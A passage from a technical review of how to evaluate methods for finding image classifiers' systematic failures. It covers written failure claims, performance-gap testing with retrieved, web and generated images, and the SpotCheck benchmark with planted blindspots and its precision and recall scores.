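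Writing the description also tests whether a group of errors is coherent, without needing a formula for coherence. Someone looking at ten unrelated errors will struggle to describe them all and may settle for a description that fits three. A claim based on three images is more likely to be wrong about new ones. A lucky guess can still turn out right, so this difference in accuracy appears only on average, over many groups and readers.

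### Writing a claim from a returned group

Johnson and colleagues had people do this step. Participants first saw 40 random photographs of a class, such as giraffes, along with the classifier's accuracy on the whole class. They then saw the top 20 images of one returned group, with red borders around the images where the classifier had missed the object. They wrote a description of the group, clicked on the images that matched it and rated how hard the group was to describe.

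The instructions asked for one concept that fitted as many of the 20 images as possible, preferably at least five. They also asked for a description that would let another person quickly decide whether a new image belongs. If 15 images show tennis rackets with dogs and five show tennis rackets with people, the right answer is "tennis rackets with dogs". The team added the one-concept rule after a pilot in which people wrote claims like "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". Such claims are hard to score because, if the classifier fails only on silhouettes, its accuracy on the new images depends on how many silhouettes the researchers happen to collect.

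When a blindspot discovery method returns a group of images, the reader can see the failures directly, but generalising from 20 selected images to every image of the same kind is risky.

### Writing a claim from saliency maps

As with the chest drain, a reader of saliency maps has to infer first what the model relies on and then where it fails. For example, a reader who infers that a tennis racket classifier relies on people might then infer that it fails on rackets without people.

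Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, studied a classifier for which the inference from "relies on people" to "misses rackets without people" is correct. Hiding the people in photographs that contained both a person and a racket changed the prediction 63% of the time. On unedited photographs, the classifier detected 86.6% of rackets with people and only 41.2% of rackets without. But a reader might not have learned from a saliency map that the classifier relies on people. The paper shows a map from which one could easily conclude that the person didn't matter. Yet the classifier no longer detected the racket after the team removed the person from that picture, and it still reported a racket after they removed the racket instead.

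Saliency maps can also lead to the opposite mistake, where a reader predicts a failure that has no basis. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found that the maps often highlighted a hospital tag even when the model did not rely on it.

Even a correct statement about reliance does not determine the performance gap. Let $q$ be the share of a class's images that contain a cue, and let $a_1$ and $a_0$ be the model's accuracy with and without it. The gap for "images without the cue" is the accuracy on the whole class minus $a_0$:

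$$\big[q\,a_1 + (1-q)\,a_0\big] - a_0 = q\,(a_1 - a_0).$$

About 99% of the racket photographs include a person, so the gap is $0.99 \times 45.4$, or about 45 percentage points. If the model can use other features when the cue is missing, $a_1 - a_0$ may be close to zero. It can also be negative.

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, measured how often this happens. They found at least one spurious feature in 357 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each of these 357 classes, they compared accuracy on the ten test images where the spurious features were strongest with accuracy on the ten where they were weakest. All 89 models were less accurate when the cues were weak, by 10 to 30 points on average across classes. In 15.7% of the classes, however, the models did worse when the cues were strong. The most striking case was "car wheel",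 where accuracy was 54.2 points lower on images that prominently showed the body of the car. The models presumably answered "car", because bodywork is stronger evidence for a car than for a wheel. Some of these errors are labelling problems, because many of the images contain objects from several classes. Still, a reader who inferred "fails on wheels without a car" from "relies on bodywork" would have the effect backwards.

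Checking the direction takes fairly little work once somebody has named the cue. *SpurLens* (2025) automatically computes similar gaps for multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. For 20 pairs of objects and cues, its results had a correlation of 0.988 with those based on human labels. But this check is part of the testing step, and a reader who has only the maps can't perform it.

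Reliance can also cause two kinds of error. The racket classifier missed rackets when nobody was in the picture, and all its false detections were on images with people. A written claim should therefore state which error it predicts. Under Johnson and colleagues' one-class-at-a-time setup, "sees rackets that aren't there when people are present" would get no credit, even though it is true and the maps support it equally well.

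In a user study by Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, saliency maps helped people notice particular features but only slightly helped them predict what a classifier would do. Participants listed features they thought the classifier was sensitive to, then predicted whether it would recognise the object in a new image. They were right 60.7% of the time with saliency maps and 55.1% without.

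### A worked example: the tench

*Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) is a visualization tool that summarises how a network recognises a whole class. It finds the internal features that respond most strongly across the images of a class, traces which earlier features influence them, and draws the result as a graph. The team used it to examine how InceptionV1, a widely used ImageNet classifier, recognises the tench, a yellow-brown fish.

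The early layers of the graph contained detectors for fingers, hands and people, but none for fish or water. Fish and scale detectors appeared only in a middle layer, and they responded to the body of the fish, not to its eyes, face or fins. One important feature responded to hands holding a fish. The team then checked the training photographs and found that most showed a person holding up a tench. By comparison, the graph for the lionfish, which people rarely hold because its spines are venomous, had no people detectors.

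Because Summit describes a whole class, the reader doesn't have to combine dozens of separate maps, but they still have to infer where the model fails from what it relies on. Hohman and colleagues reported what the network relied on, and Plumb and colleagues later stated the implied blindspot, that the model should do worse on tench without people holding them.

Plumb and colleagues examined a two-dimensional map of a classifier's embedding and suspected that this claim was too broad. Tench without people fell into different groups, and the classifier seemed confident about some of them. The researchers searched Google Images for new photographs of three kinds and measured the classifier's accuracy on each.

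| Description | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tench held by people | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| Tench in a net | 39 of 40 | 97.5% |
| Tench underwater | 35 of 40 | 87.5% |

The classifier recognised the fish in the net almost every time, even though nobody was holding it, so removing the hands is not enough to make the classifier fail. Across the two kinds of image without hands, it got 74 of 80 right, or 92.5%. Five of the six errors were on fish underwater, so "tench underwater" is a better claim about the failure than one about missing hands.

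Even this narrower claim rests on only five errors. If the classifier were equally good at held and underwater tench, all five errors would fall into the same group about 5% of the time. The example is stronger evidence against the broad claim than for the narrow one.

The broad claim probably failed because hands were only one of the features the network could use. Summit had also found detectors for the body and scales, which are both visible when a fish is in a net. The training photographs were weak evidence too, because a model may not depend on a correlation in its training data, even a strong one. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar built training sets in which two objects appeared together to varying degrees. For 5 of the 13 pairs, the models lost little or no accuracy on balanced test images, even when the objects almost always appeared together in training.

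### Choosing what the reader sees

A discovery method selects its own images, but a person has to choose which images get saliency maps. According to Adebayo and colleagues, a map can confirm that a classifier relies on a visible spurious signal only if the image contains the signal and the map explains the class that the signal predicts. A developer who doesn't yet suspect the signal cannot choose images on that basis.

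Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, criticise evaluations that show people only examples containing the fault, because this assumes perfect selection. To demonstrate the problem, they trained a text classifier on film reviews after removing all negative reviews containing the word "movie", so the model learned to treat the word as praise. On test reviews with that word, its accuracy fell to 47.5%, about the level of guessing. But fewer than 3.3% of reviews contained the word. Even with perfectly accurate explanations for 20 random reviews, a reader would probably miss the pattern, because they would have at most about a 49% chance of seeing even one such review and a 14% chance of seeing two or more.

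Showing maps only for misclassified images doesn't help if those images lack the cue, as with the missed X-rays that had no drains. Alqaraawi and colleagues noticed in pilot studies that maps of correct detections were more informative than maps of errors. They settled on 12 examples per question: six correct detections, three missed objects and three false detections. This mixture seems sensible for the protocol too, because the reader needs to see both what the model relies on and where it goes wrong.

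The number of examples is a compromise. When Alqaraawi and colleagues showed people too many, people tended to look at only some, and too few might not have given them enough information. Johnson and colleagues limited their groups to 20 images for similar reasons, although several participants said they would have liked more. Showing the same number of items from each tool doesn't necessarily make the comparison fair, because a heatmap probably takes longer to interpret than a photograph.

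### How precise a claim must be

*Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) tested a tool for tracking and checking such claims, and three participants were unsure how specific to make theirs. A broad claim like "tench without people" mixes images the model handles well with images it doesn't, which shrinks the measured gap. A very narrow claim, such as "tench underwater beside a rock", might describe a real failure but leave out most of the affected images, and researchers may not find enough new examples to test it. A reasonable rule is to ask readers to describe the broadest group of images on which they still expect the model to do clearly worse.

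Vague words are a problem even when the level of detail is right. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a model that fails on stop signs "far away from the camera". One person might count any sign across the street, and another only signs that are barely visible. Measured accuracy could differ a lot between these readings, and researchers who had already seen the results could choose the one that suited them.

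To prevent this, the instructions in their study discouraged ambiguous descriptions and suggested replacing "small tennis rackets" with "tennis rackets designed for children". That is clearer, but the reader may have meant rackets that look small in the image, which would include an adult's racket at the far end of a court but not a child's racket close to the camera. A measurable definition, such as "the racket covers less than 2% of the image", would often preserve the meaning better.

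When a description was still open to interpretation, Johnson and colleagues wrote a labelling guide based on the images the participant had marked as matching. For one participant's description, "a photo of people feeding a giraffe", the guide required at least one person in the picture and food either in the person's hand or in the giraffe's mouth. The people applying the guide didn't know which method had produced the claim or whether the model had classified the new images correctly, so they could not adjust the meaning to favour any method.

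### Whether the task is unfair to explanations

Someone who works on saliency maps could object that the maps explain why a model made a prediction, whereas the protocol scores claims about where the model fails. Discovery methods are designed to find failures, so they start with an advantage. The tench example supports this objection. Summit revealed something surprising and apparently true about the network, but the claim derived from it would have scored poorly.

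The protocol measures how useful a tool is for finding failures, and its results apply only to that task. Idahl and colleagues likewise define an explanation's usefulness relative to a particular task. Results can differ even between closely related tasks. For example, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) found that saliency methods could reveal a model's reliance on a spurious background but could not conclusively separate mislabelled training examples from normal ones. Finding failures is a fair task to test because developers already use explanations for it.

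Researchers can reduce the disadvantage by asking readers for two sentences, one about what the model relies on and one about where it fails. They can test the first by removing the object it names from the images, as Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar did with people and rackets. If readers often get the first sentence right and the second wrong, the maps are informative but readers have trouble inferring failures from them.

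Knowing where a model fails may not be enough to repair it. Plumb and colleagues found that a classifier did badly on cups in sports stadiums. The classifier might have relied on dining tables to recognise cups, or the cups might have shrunk to a few pixels when the software resized the photographs. "Cups in sports stadiums" is a correct claim in either case, but more varied training photographs would address the first cause and higher resolution the second. An explanation that distinguished between the two causes would help a developer, but this protocol would not score it any higher.

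## Testing the claim on new images

In the second step, researchers gather images that fit the written description and measure how well the classifier does on them. Plumb and colleagues require whoever picks the images to go by the description alone, without knowing which ones the model gets right. This removes the distortion in the zebra example, because new images of zebras with people would reveal the model's true accuracy on them.

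The new images can come from an outside source or from the set that the discovery method searched. Using the searched set takes less work, but the test may then include the original errors. Suppose 10 of 40 matching images are errors the reader has already seen, and the model gets 27 of the other 30 right. Its accuracy is 67.5% on all 40 images but 90% on the unseen ones. Leaving out every image the reader saw avoids this problem.

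### The performance gap

Let $D$ be all the available images of a class and $\Phi$ the ones that fit the description. Johnson and colleagues define the performance gap of a model $f$ as

$$\text{Gap}(f, \Phi) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = y] \;-\; \frac{1}{|\Phi|}\sum_{(x,y) \in \Phi} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = y],$$

which is the accuracy on the whole class minus the accuracy on the described group. The claim counts as correct if the gap exceeds a threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.2$, a model that recognises 80% of all giraffes must recognise fewer than 60% of the giraffes in the description.

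The rule is slightly harder for broad claims to meet because the whole class includes the described group. A group that makes up half the class has to do more than 40 points worse than the other half, while a rare group has to do only slightly more than 20 points worse than the rest. The rule also can't work for classes the model barely recognises, since no group can score 20 points below a class accuracy of 15%. Johnson and colleagues chose their classes from objects that the model detected at least half the time.

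No value of $\tau$ suits every purpose, since a 10-point gap might be tolerable in a photo album but unacceptable in a hospital. Johnson and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.2 for their main results and repeated the analysis with values from 0.1 to 0.4.

### Finding matching images with CLIP

To calculate the gap exactly, somebody would have to check every image of a class against every claim. Johnson and colleagues had 180 claims, so they estimated each gap from a sample. They searched for matching images with CLIP, the image-text network that Domino uses:

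1. Turn the claim into a caption, usually one that starts "a photo of a giraffe and".
2. Rank all images of the class by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the caption's.
3. Look through the top 80 and keep the first 40 that match, according to the labelling guide for that claim.
4. Retrieve the 100 images most similar to "a photo of a giraffe" as a comparison sample.
5. Subtract the model's accuracy on the matching images from its accuracy on the comparison sample.

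The comparison sample in step 4 may seem unnecessary, because the model's accuracy on the whole class was already known. But the images at the top of CLIP's ranking are not typical of the class:

| Class | Accuracy on the 100 retrieved images | Accuracy on the whole class |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Train | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Giraffe | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Skis | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Broccoli | 0.88 | 0.58 |

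Johnson and colleagues suspect that CLIP gives the highest scores to iconic views, in which nothing hides the object, and that these views are also easy for a classifier. They do not explain why the bias is reversed for skis.

The verdict on a claimed blindspot can depend on the baseline. Suppose the model detects broccoli in 65% of the images retrieved for some description. Its accuracy on broccoli in general is 58%, so the claim looks wrong. But its accuracy on images retrieved for broccoli alone is 88%, and that 23-point gap exceeds the threshold of $\tau = 0.2$, so the claim looks right. The second comparison is fairer if CLIP's tendency to retrieve easy pictures affects both searches equally. It may not, because a search for broccoli with other food could well return crowded plates instead of iconic views.

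### Two other versions of the search

Johnson and colleagues tried two alternatives. One compared the same matching images with the whole class, which made most claims harder to confirm, for the reason the broccoli example shows.

CLIP often treats a caption as a bag of words, so a search for "a giraffe and zebra" may return pictures that match "giraffe" strongly but contain no zebra. Contrastive search instead ranks images by how much better they fit the claim's caption than the plain class caption. Suppose a close-up of a giraffe has a similarity of 0.29 to "a giraffe and zebra" and 0.30 to "a giraffe", while a distant shot of both animals has 0.27 and 0.24. Plain search puts the close-up first, but contrastive search puts the distant shot first because adding the zebra to the caption raises its similarity by 0.03 and lowers the close-up's by 0.01.

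The team compared the two searches on five test claims, taking the top 80 images for each. With contrastive search, 75% of the images matched the description, compared with 48% for plain search. The model's accuracy on the retrieved images was 35% with contrastive search and 65% with plain search. Part of that difference comes from images that didn't match, which the annotators would have thrown out. Among matching images only, the accuracies were 30% and 47%. The remaining 17-point difference is nearly as large as $\tau$ and comes entirely from the search method.

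The two alternatives are probably biased in opposite directions. Both compare the images they find with the whole class. Plain search mostly finds easy images, which makes the gap look too small, while contrastive search finds hard ones, which makes it look too large. At $\tau = 0.2$, 37% of claims passed with plain search, 51% with the original version, and 68% with contrastive search. The three tools in the study ranked in the same order under all versions, so the bias seems to matter less for comparing tools than for judging a single claim. A developer who plans to act on one claim should check that it passes under more than one search.

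### Claims with too few images

Plain search found fewer than 15 matching images for 44 of the 180 claims, and Johnson and colleagues left these claims out of their results on correctness. Contrastive search reduced the number of such claims to 20.

Each tool produced 60 claims, but not all of them could be tested. The study's appendix lists 51 testable claims for the baseline of random errors, 44 for PlaneSpot and 43 for Domino (138 in total, two more than in the main text). The two discovery methods therefore each lost nearly twice as many claims as the baseline. One likely reason is that people describe a coherent group more specifically, and a specific description fits fewer images. Nobody knows how many of the untested claims were correct, so a comparison of tools should report their number for each tool.

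### How uncertain a measured gap is

A sample of 40 images leaves a good deal to chance. Suppose the model gets 24 of 40 matching images right and 88 of 100 comparison images. The accuracies are 0.60 and 0.88, so the measured gap is 0.28. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{40} + \frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{100}} \approx 0.084,$$

and the 95% interval is $0.28 \pm 1.96 \times 0.084$, or roughly 0.12 to 0.44. The model almost certainly does worse on the described images. Whether it does worse by more than 20 points remains open, even though the measured gap is comfortably above the threshold.

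Most of the uncertainty comes from the 40 matching images, so a larger comparison sample barely helps. With the same accuracies throughout, the interval changes like this:

| Matching images | Comparison images | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 0.02 to 0.54 |
| 40 | 100 | 0.12 to 0.44 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 0.13 to 0.43 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 0.21 to 0.35 |

With 15 matching images, the minimum in the study, the test can hardly distinguish a severe blindspot from a trivial one. The test of the claim at $\tau = 0.2$ is conclusive only in the last row.

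Samples of 40 and 100 will also put some claims on the wrong side of the threshold. If the class accuracy is 0.88, a claim with a true gap of 0.12 passes about one time in seven, and a claim with a true gap of 0.28 fails about one time in six. These mistakes partly cancel out when researchers average over many claims to compare tools. For a single claim, it is safer to call the claim correct if the whole interval lies above $\tau$, wrong if it all lies below, and unsettled otherwise.

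The calculation assumes the images are independent random draws from all images that fit the description. Top search results aren't random draws, so the interval doesn't account for retrieval bias.

### Photographs from the web

An ordinary test set may contain only a handful of matching images, but the web has far more. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a collection of 5 billion captioned images. Their tool, AdaVision, helps a person look for failures by steering each new search towards images like those the model has already got wrong. These images would be useless for measuring a gap, because the model's answers determined which ones were found. For the final test, the team therefore searched by description alone, kept the first 50 images that matched, and excluded any that AdaVision's users had already seen.

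Domino produced the description "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" for one group of errors. The description is clear, but the classifier failed on only 10% of new images that fitted it. With 90% accuracy on these images, the classifier cannot be 20 points less accurate on them than on others.

Web search seems to favour easy images too. On pictures retrieved with plain captions such as "a photo of a banana", the strongest classifier failed 1.33% of the time, against 11.47% on images from ImageNet's validation set. Part of this difference arises because ImageNet counts an answer as wrong if it names an object in the picture other than the labelled one. The choice of web source mattered less. For 30 descriptions of failures, Gao and colleagues collected 50 images each from LAION-5B and from Google Images, and the classifier's accuracy was 72.6% on the LAION-5B images and 76.7% on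 the Google images.

They warn that LAION-5B may not suit specialised fields such as medical or satellite imagery, and that CLIP's search gets worse as descriptions become more complicated. Descriptions that depend on who is doing what to whom are especially difficult. For example, a search for a dog chasing a cyclist might also return cyclists chasing dogs.

A person has to discard such mistakes, which limits how many claims a team can test. *Classifier-to-Bias* (Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated procedure for people who download a classifier and have no labelled images. Once it has a list of possible biases, it retrieves images for each one and runs the classifier on them. Without a human check, retrieval errors can be mistaken for classifier errors. In Johnson and colleagues' small test, more than half the images from plain CLIP search did not fit the claim.

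*DASH* (2025) describes a search for a related failure, in which a vision-language model reports an object that isn't in the picture. The search can start from words or from an artificial image made to cause the error, but it uses these only to find real photographs. When the model makes the error on one of those photographs, a second search looks for similar ones to see whether the failure extends to them. This is a good way to find unusual scenes without testing on artificial pictures. However, because the second search starts from a known failure, the error rate among the photographs it finds may be higher than the rate among all images that fit the description.

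If neither a test set nor the web has enough suitable images, someone has to take new photographs. A company that suspects its cars miss stop signs in snow may have to drive them somewhere snowy and collect images from the cars' own cameras. But forty pictures from one drive share the same weather, light and roads, so they provide less information than forty from different places, and the interval above would be too narrow.

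### Generated images

An image generator can quickly produce hundreds of pictures of almost any description. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, used one to find and test classifier failures. They generated pictures of a known object, had a captioning model describe the ones the classifier got wrong, and generated more pictures from those descriptions. They counted a description as a failure if the classifier made more errors than expected on the new pictures. The failures also occurred on images from other generators and on real photographs from Google.

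Generating images is especially useful for groups that are too rare to find. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) searched combinations of attributes for descriptions that produced images the classifier handled badly. Johnson and colleagues had to leave narrow claims of this sort untested.

A generator can also produce matched comparisons. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) tested each claim that a model relies on a feature by generating 10 images with the feature and 10 without it. Their score is the share of the 20 images on which the model's response was high or low as the claim predicted. In one case, the claim was that a model recognised teddy bears by their educational settings. The model's response was highest when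 a child was playing with the bear, so the software narrowed the claim to interaction with a child. Such a revision is useful, but the new claim needs to be tested on new images because it was based on the old ones. With only 20 images, each one also changes the score by 5 percentage points.

The main difficulty is that a result on generated images may not hold for real ones. *Dataset Interfaces* (2023) requires that test images show the described condition, contain the object as it appears in the original data, and be quick to obtain. Generators easily meet the third requirement, but the second is still a problem in 2026. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports an experiment with 32,200 images from four current generators, prompted with descriptions of real photographs. A classifier could tell the generated images from the real ones with very high confidence.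 Another classifier, trained on correctly labelled generated images and deliberately mislabelled real ones, did badly on real images, but a test on generated images alone would not have revealed this. Nobody would train a classifier this way in practice, but the experiment proves that good results on generated images do not guarantee good results on real ones.

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) suggests three likely reasons why generated images make poor training data: distorted texture and structure, distorted fine detail, and a drift away from real images combined with a loss of variety. All three could also affect tests that use generated images. If forty generated pictures of a fish underwater are near-copies, they provide far fewer than forty independent observations.

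The most direct measurement of generated test images comes from medicine. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 in chest CT images and measured their performance for patient groups defined by sex and age. They compared two substitutes with a reference set of 71,037 real images: a set of 16,761 real images and a generated set as large as the reference. They scored the classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.

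| Size of the group in the small real set | Average error, small real set | Average error, generated set |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,500 images | 0.183 | 0.081 |
| 1,500 images or more | 0.070 | 0.178 |

Generated images were better where real ones were scarce, and worse elsewhere. They also ranked the seven groups the team could compare in the same order as the reference, which the small set of real images did not. This suggests using generated images to decide which groups to investigate, and real images to measure the gap wherever there are enough of them.

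The study covers one generator and one dataset, and its design probably makes the generator look better than it is. The team drew both real test sets from a pool of images, about 72% of which were also used to train the generator. The generated images also did not always match their descriptions. A separate classifier recognised the requested age group in only 33% to 37% of them, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five groups.

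Researchers who test claims on generated images should also generate the comparison images for the class. Any general difficulty the classifier has with artificial images then affects both accuracies and partly cancels out, much as Johnson and colleagues' second CLIP sample was meant to cancel the bias of the search. Even a small set of real photographs would be a valuable check.

### Testing for a trend

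All these measurements treat an image as either fitting the description or not, then compare the gap with a fixed threshold. Zhang and colleagues object that error rates vary so much between kinds of image that a fixed threshold is hard to choose. Their method for object detectors, GH-ESD, tests for a rising trend in errors instead.

To rate how closely an object fits the description, the method takes a vision-language model's raw scores for the answers "yes" and "no", $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, and converts them into a degree of fit:

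$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}.$$

It discards objects with a fit $c$ of 0.5 or less, sorts the rest, and slides a window along the sorted list. Within each window it fits a straight line to the errors as a function of $c$. The description passes if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. A slope of 0.2 sustained from $c = 0.5$ to $c = 1$ would raise the error rate by 10 percentage points. Some descriptions have too few objects for a verdict, as happened with cars almost completely hidden by trees.

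This test would reject the false claim about zebras with people, because the error rate would stay near 10% however clearly a person appeared in the image. It can be used on any written claim, including one that a reader derived from saliency maps. Nobody has to sort images by hand, but the test depends on the vision-language model interpreting the description correctly.

Taking the steepest window makes the test easy to pass by chance when there are few objects. If a window contains five objects with fits of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.88, and the detector gets only the last two wrong, the slope is 15. That is far above 0.2, but two errors among five objects are weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that requires a statistically significant rank correlation of at least 0.5. It performed about equally well on their benchmark, with an F1 of 0.78 against 0.77, and seems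 the safer choice for small samples.

The test can also miss a real blindspot. If a detector fails on 60% of all objects that fit a description, whether the fit is 0.6 or 0.95, the description fails the test because the error rate, though high, does not change with the fit. This is most likely when a feature is either present or absent, as with a chest drain. A performance gap would reveal such a blindspot and measure how serious the failure is. The gap, with its interval, should therefore remain the main score for comparing tools, with the trend as a second check where there are enough images to calculate it.

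## Planting known blindspots so that misses can be counted

A test on new images shows whether a written claim is right, but not how many failures the reader missed. Suppose a classifier has four blindspots and a reader correctly describes one of them. That claim passes the test, but the other three blindspots stay hidden. They matter even to a developer who repairs the first one, because techniques for fixing a single blindspot often make a model worse on others, as Plumb and colleagues point out.

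To count misses, researchers need to know every blindspot a model has. Eyuboglu and colleagues partly achieve this by manipulating the training data so that a model fails on a group they have chosen. In one demonstration, they selected 30,000 photographs of celebrities in which glasses and neckties tended to appear together (a correlation of 0.8) and trained a network to detect neckties. The network correctly rejected 99.1% of people without neckties overall, but only about half of those who wore glasses. The team then ran Domino, which did return people with glasses and no tie. But the network may well have had other blindspots too, so the team could not be sure of counting every miss.

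### How SpotCheck works

Plumb and colleagues introduced SpotCheck alongside PlaneSpot. It replaces photographs with drawings simple enough that a program can list every way they differ, and the classifier has to decide whether a drawing contains a square. SpotCheck builds on an earlier benchmark that tested saliency maps on models with known reasoning.

1. **Choose the features.** Every image has a background and may contain a square. One to three other kinds of object can also appear, out of rectangles, circles and text. An object can be normal-sized or small, blue or orange, solid or striped, and the background can be white or grey, plain or speckled. SpotCheck picks six to eight such features to vary and keeps the others fixed. Each varying feature takes one of its two values at random in every image.
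2. **Choose the blindspots.** Each model gets one to three. A blindspot is a combination of five to seven feature values, such as "a striped blue square and orange text on a speckled background".
3. **Flip the labels.** Inside a blindspot, every training and validation image carries the wrong label, so an image with a square says "no square". The test images all keep their correct labels.
4. **Train the classifier.** Plumb and colleagues used ResNet-18, a small standard network.
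5. **Check the result.** The classifier should fail on images inside the blindspots and nowhere else. In the team's experiments, accuracy was close to zero inside them and about 99% outside.

The last step makes the list of true blindspots complete. An accuracy of 99% leaves a little room for doubt, since a combination of seven features makes up only $1/2^7$, or 0.8%, of the images. The remaining errors could therefore include one extra blindspot of that size. Anyone using SpotCheck can rule this out by calculating the accuracy for each combination of features separately, which is easy because there are at most a few hundred combinations.

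### The four scores

Once the true blindspots $\Psi_1, \dots, \Psi_M$ are known, Plumb and colleagues score a method's returned groups $\hat\Psi_1, \dots, \hat\Psi_K$ in four steps. Blindspot precision is the simple overlap score described earlier. If group $\hat\Psi_k$ contains $n_k$ images, and $n_{km}$ of them lie in the true blindspot $\Psi_m$, it is

$$BP_{km} = \frac{n_{km}}{n_k}.$$

If this share is at least $\lambda_p$, the group belongs to the blindspot. For SpotCheck, $\lambda_p = 0.8$, so that a person looking at the group would see few irrelevant images.

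Blindspot recall is the share of the true blindspot that the groups belonging to it cover together. With $U_m$ for all the images in those groups, it is

$$BR_m = \frac{|U_m \cap \Psi_m|}{|\Psi_m|}.$$

Because $U_m$ pools the groups, a method loses nothing by splitting a blindspot. The discovery rate is then the share of true blindspots with a recall of at least $\lambda_r$, also 0.8 for SpotCheck:

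$$DR = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left[BR_m \ge \lambda_r\right].$$

Finally, the false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that belong to no true blindspot:

$$FDR = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left[\max_m BP_{km} < \lambda_p\right].$$

Two conventions make the published false discovery rates lower than this formula alone would. Plumb and colleagues let every method return more groups than there were blindspots, so they count only as many groups from the top of a method's list as it needs to reach its discovery rate. They also leave out any model for which a method discovered nothing, since there is no natural place to stop counting. Returning ten useless groups for one model therefore lowers a method's discovery rate but doesn't affect its false discovery rate.

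### When two lists describe the same failures

Knowing where a model fails is not quite the same as knowing its list of blindspots, because several lists can describe the same failures. Plumb and colleagues explain this with two features. Let the first be whether there is a circle and the second whether the background is grey or white, and suppose the model is wrong on every image with a circle, a grey background or both:

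| | White background | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| **No circle** | Correct | Wrong |
| **Circle** | Wrong | Wrong |

The researchers might have planted two blindspots, "circle" and "no circle on grey", while a method might return "circle on white" and "grey". Both lists cover the same three combinations (circle on white, circle on grey, and no circle on grey), so the method has described the failures perfectly.

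Its discovery rate is nevertheless zero. Suppose each cell has 100 images. The 100 images of circles on white all lie in the planted blindspot "circle", but they are only half of it. The 200 images with grey backgrounds divide equally between the two planted blindspots, so as a group they have a precision of 0.5 for each and belong to neither. Recall is therefore 0.5 for "circle" and 0 for the other blindspot, both below the threshold.

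SpotCheck avoids the problem by requiring any two blindspots to differ in the values of at least two features that both specify. With only two features, "circle on grey" and "no circle on white" would be a valid pair, but no third blindspot could be added. SpotCheck therefore needs six to eight features and such detailed blindspots. The rule also makes the blindspots in one model less varied than if they were chosen freely, because each new one must satisfy the rule with every earlier one.

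### Scoring written claims

Plumb and colleagues apply these formulas only to the groups that discovery methods return. But the formulas require only a set of images, and in SpotCheck a written claim can specify one. Every image comes with a list of its feature values, so a program can collect all test images that match a description. If this set, $\Phi$, replaces $\hat\Psi_k$ in the formulas, the claim has a precision and contributes to recall, whichever tool prompted it. This follows from the definitions, and the team did not test it with readers.

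A small dataset that Plumb and colleagues use as an illustration shows how it would work. Its images vary in three ways: whether there is a square, whether there is a circle, and whether the circle is blue or orange. The blindspot is "square and circle". Suppose the test set has 400 images with squares, of which 200 have no circle, 100 have a blue circle and 100 have an orange one. The blindspot then contains 200 images, and a reader makes three claims:

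| Claim | Precision | Blindspot covered so far |
|---|---|---|
| "Square and blue circle" | 100/100 = 1 | 100/200 = 0.5 |
| "Square and orange circle" | 100/100 = 1 | 200/200 = 1 |
| "Any square" | 200/400 = 0.5 | No change |

If the reader had stopped after the first claim, the discovery rate would be 0, because a recall of 0.5 is too low. The second claim completes the coverage and raises the discovery rate to 1. The third has a precision below 0.8, so it belongs to no blindspot and counts as false. For all three claims together, the false discovery rate is 1/3. (This counts every claim, which seems right for readers, who write a few sentences and don't rank them.)

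The performance gap from the previous section would not have exposed the weakness of the first claim. The model misclassifies almost every image with a square and a blue circle, but only about half of all images with squares, so the gap is about 50 points and the claim passes easily. Only the recall shows that the reader has missed the orange circles.

For models like these, the gap and the precision are closely related. Suppose the accuracy is exactly 0 inside the blindspots and 1 outside, and let $q$ be the share of the class that lies in blindspots. If there is only one blindspot, the accuracy on the described images is $1 - BP$, so

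$$\text{Gap} = (1 - q) - (1 - BP) = BP - q.$$

The two tests still disagree about claims that are slightly too broad. Suppose a blindspot has five features, one of which is the presence of a square. The blindspot makes up $1/2^4$, or about 6%, of images with squares. A reader who names every feature except a colour describes twice as many images as the blindspot contains. The precision is 0.5, so this is a false discovery under SpotCheck's threshold. The gap is $0.5 - 0.06 = 0.44$, or 44 points, more than double the 20 points that Johnson and colleagues required in their user study.

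Adding a superfluous feature to the description is no safer, because it halves the recall. With thresholds of 0.8, a reader therefore gets credit for a blindspot only by naming nearly every feature correctly or by covering it with several narrower claims. That seems too strict for people. An experiment with readers would work better if it used blindspots of two or three features, or reported precision and recall alongside the verdicts.

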